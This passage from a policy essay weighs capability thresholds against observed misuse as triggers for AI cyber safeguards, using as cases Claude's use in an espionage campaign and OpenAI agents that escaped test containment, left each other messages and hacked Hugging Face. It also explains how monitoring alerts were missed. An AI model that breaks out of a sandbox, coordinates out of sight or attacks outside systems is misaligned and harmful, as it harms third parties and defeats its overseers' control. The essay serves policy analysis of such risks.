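heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted an objection from another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to check their systems for intruders. This is the most persuasive criticism. Graham testified that Anthropic shared such indicators with partners, including other AI developers, but the public still has to rely on the company's own account for most of what happened.

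The criticism that the attacks were unoriginal is weaker, because Anthropic agreed that the hackers used no fundamentally new techniques. The remaining dispute is over uplift, meaning how much Claude added to what the group could already do. Claude only saved some labour if a skilled group could have run the same campaign with ordinary scripts, but it let the group attack far more targets if the work would otherwise have needed ten people. Anthropic's evidence favours the second account but doesn't show how large the difference was, because there is no comparison group.

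### The response, and the level that did not change

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for malicious cyber activity and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The campaign did not change any capability level. Neither Anthropic's report nor Graham's prepared testimony mentions a change, and the Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold. Claude Opus 4.5, released later that November, stayed at ASL-3. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called this "a non-trivial decision", but because of autonomy and weapons rather than hacking. Anthropic (2026) still reported cyber tests separately from its policy evaluations in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and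 did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July.

Under OpenAI's definitions, the campaign might well have justified a High rating, because Claude had automated much of the work of finding and exploiting flaws in real organisations' networks. A strict rater could object that people approved each attack. The same evidence could therefore have raised a model's cyber rating at OpenAI but not at a company that has no cyber levels.

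Anthropic was able to act quickly without a capability level because a company can ban accounts used for espionage without first deciding how capable its model is. But outsiders had no promise against which to judge the response. Anthropic decided what to improve and when it had done enough, whereas with a threshold it would at least have committed to some response in advance.

In his testimony, Graham asked Congress to support more government testing of models' capabilities, better sharing of threat intelligence, and tools for defenders. The misuse observed in the campaign gave Congress a reason to care about capability tests, which might reveal the next dangerous model before anyone misused it.

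### More attacks from cheaper models

A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) concerns software that lets AI agents search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security testers originally developed such software for defensive work. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

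The NCSC found that the weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the incidents it had seen. The tools gave typical attackers no ability they couldn't already obtain, but made their attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions through existing methods up to 2027, with most groups using commercial or open models, and so far that looks about right.

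Attackers also no longer seem to need much skill in directing the models. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many used older models whose safeguards were easy to defeat. These accounts make it much harder to doubt that attackers can get results like those Anthropic reported, though they do not prove that Anthropic described the 2025 campaign accurately.

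A capability level could fail to reflect this increase. If attacks become cheap enough for criminals to launch ten times as many, expected harm can rise tenfold even though no model has become more capable. Raters who look for the most advanced attack a model can carry out would see no change.

Account bans would not have stopped much of it either. Anthropic could ban the spies because they were using its servers. When someone downloads an open model, its developer has no account to ban and usually no record of what the person does. Graham made a related point in arguing for export controls on advanced chips, saying that Anthropic could detect the Chinese hackers because they had to use an American company's system. For a model with downloadable weights, the decision to release it may be the developer's last chance to prevent misuse, and that decision has to rely on evidence about capability.

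The increase also took time to detect. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, software makers were finding many more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two statements are about slightly different things, but they suggest that even a national agency may need a couple of months to recognise a trend.

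On 1 December the NCSC issued a second warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two OpenAI models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. This time the evidence was a test rather than a record of attacks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security patches within hours. Much the same precautions would have helped against the autumn attacks. Whether the evidence comes from tests or real attacks matters less to an organisation defending its own network than to an AI developer deciding whether to release a model.

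### A harmful act by a model under test

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face, a real company, though nobody had asked them to attack it. The event was therefore neither just a test result nor a case of deliberate misuse. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classed it as a malfunction during testing that led to a cyberattack.

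OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account. OpenAI was running many copies of its models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to get online and leave messages for one another, then searched outside systems for answers. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' improvised message board, which suggests that persistence on apparently impossible problems was a major cause of this behavior.

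The incident is less alarming as a guide to how the models would behave for customers, because they were running with reduced safeguards and, as Fortune (2026) stressed, were trying to complete the assigned test rather than pursue a goal of their own. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold when the test used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The incident was still strong evidence of capability, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in systems real companies were using.

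An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. The monitors it already used on other work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied them to these tests.

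OpenAI paused training, extended its monitoring and isolated the research model's weights. It had no hostile customer to ban. On 18 August it cited both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for stronger safeguards, although it had said that Astra took no part in the break-in. The incident and the rating led to overlapping responses, but for different reasons. Astra's tests showed how much damage a model might do, while the break-in showed that OpenAI's models could attack outsiders without being asked and that its staff might not stop them in time.

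### Capability and intent

In *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma* (1958), the political scientist J. David Singer offered a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Writing about hostile states, he proposed that the threat one government perceives in another is the other's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. A well-armed ally and a hostile state without weapons both seem unthreatening, because in each case one factor is close to zero.

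A capability threshold is used to estimate the first factor. Observed misuse is evidence about the second, and often about the first too, since a successful attack requires some ability. A model may or may not have crossed the threshold, and misuse may or may not have been observed, which gives four combinations, each suited to a different decision by the developer.

| | Little observed misuse | Much observed misuse |
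|---|---|---|
| High capability | Pre-release safeguards | Pre-release safeguards, plus account bans and monitoring |
| Low capability | Neither, beyond ordinary rules of use | Account bans and monitoring |

Astra belonged in the top left when OpenAI restricted it. A weak model that many fraudsters use to write messages belongs in the bottom right, where removing the fraudsters does more good than withholding the model from everyone. The espionage campaign is harder to place because Anthropic had not given Claude a cyber level. If Claude's capability was high, bans and better monitoring were not enough, and Anthropic should also have asked whether its next model needed stronger protection before release.

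The table leaves out cases that account bans cannot address, such as misuse by people who have downloaded a model, or harm a model causes inside its developer's own systems. "Little observed misuse" may mean either that nobody is misusing the model or that nobody has noticed the misuse.

### How much silence is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how little a lack of incidents can establish. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model materially helps attackers. If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone will misuse it within a year, and a 40% chance that investigators will detect that misuse if it happens. If the model doesn't help, assume there will be no misuse to detect.

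After a year without a detected case, the analyst should revise the 30%. If the model helps, the chance of a detected case was 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the chance of silence was 0.8. If the model doesn't help, silence was certain. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it helps is now

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.24 / 0.94 ≈ 26%

A year without reported cases has lowered the estimate by only about four percentage points. Even if investigators detected every case, the estimate would fall only to about 18%.

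In biology, the chance that anyone would misuse a helpful model in a given year might be 1% instead of 50%. The chance of detecting no misuse would then be 1 − 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.996, and the estimate would stay at about 30%. Better detection would hardly change this, because there would almost never be any misuse to detect. If the years are independent, the estimate after five years without detected misuse would be about 12% with the 50% chance of misuse and still about 30% in biology.

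A detected case can change the estimate much more, but it doesn't always settle the question, because attackers also try models that don't help them much. If investigators had a 20% chance of detecting misuse of a helpful model and a 5% chance for an unhelpful one, one detected case would raise the probability that the model materially helps from 30% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.035), or about 63%. The argument over Claude's share of the work mattered because people who agreed that spies had used Claude could still disagree about how much the campaign revealed about its capability.

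### Acting early or acting on real events

The best argument for capability triggers is that they let developers act before anyone gets hurt. Developers can also apply them to models that nobody outside the company has used, as OpenAI did with Astra. Evidence of misuse comes only after the fact. Anthropic caught the hackers fairly quickly, but some intrusions had already succeeded, and banning an account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic also found evidence that the hackers had passed their access to other teams.

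But a capability trigger applies regardless of who wants to use the capability, so legitimate users may lose access along with criminals, as they did with Astra's cyber functions. Developers that restrict too many harmless uses may push customers towards models with weaker safeguards.

Triggers based on misuse are better targeted. They rest on events that happened, and a company can respond by removing the people responsible without restricting other users. Observed misuse also reveals methods that testers had not thought to try. But the response can still burden legitimate users. The spies had posed as security testers, so a classifier that looks for similar behaviour will sometimes block real security testers.

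Developers need both kinds of evidence. Google's framework combines them by letting past incidents affect how strong a model's safeguards must be, without changing the model's capability level. How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on the domain.

AI developers can learn from real cyber incidents and adjust their safeguards, because incidents are frequent and most do limited damage. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 tracking codes under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, though some may not refer to cyberattacks. Malicious intent is also common, because many criminals will try any tool that makes money. Developers still need capability triggers for models strong enough to cause a disaster on first use, and for open models that they cannot withdraw.

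In biology, developers have to judge risk mainly by capability. Few people want to cause a pandemic, but one success could kill more people than years of cybercrime. It might also be the first case anyone detects, so a developer that waited for evidence of misuse could act too late. Precautionary ratings can still be wrong, and a lack of attacks can neither confirm nor refute them. Developers should therefore keep looking for better tests, so that unnecessary precautions don't burden vaccine researchers indefinitely.

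Relevant autonomy incidents often happen inside AI companies and their testing partners. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside companies' cyber tests. In these cases, the model's own tendencies matter more than human intent, and developers can study them by watching how a model behaves when a task is difficult or its restrictions are weak. This evidence can arrive before a model's release, in time to protect customers. But outsiders see it only if the company recognises an incident and discloses it, and the company has commercial reasons not to disclose it. Rules that require staff to stop a test after particular warning signs, and to report serious incidents to a regulator, would therefore help more here than another count of customer misuse.
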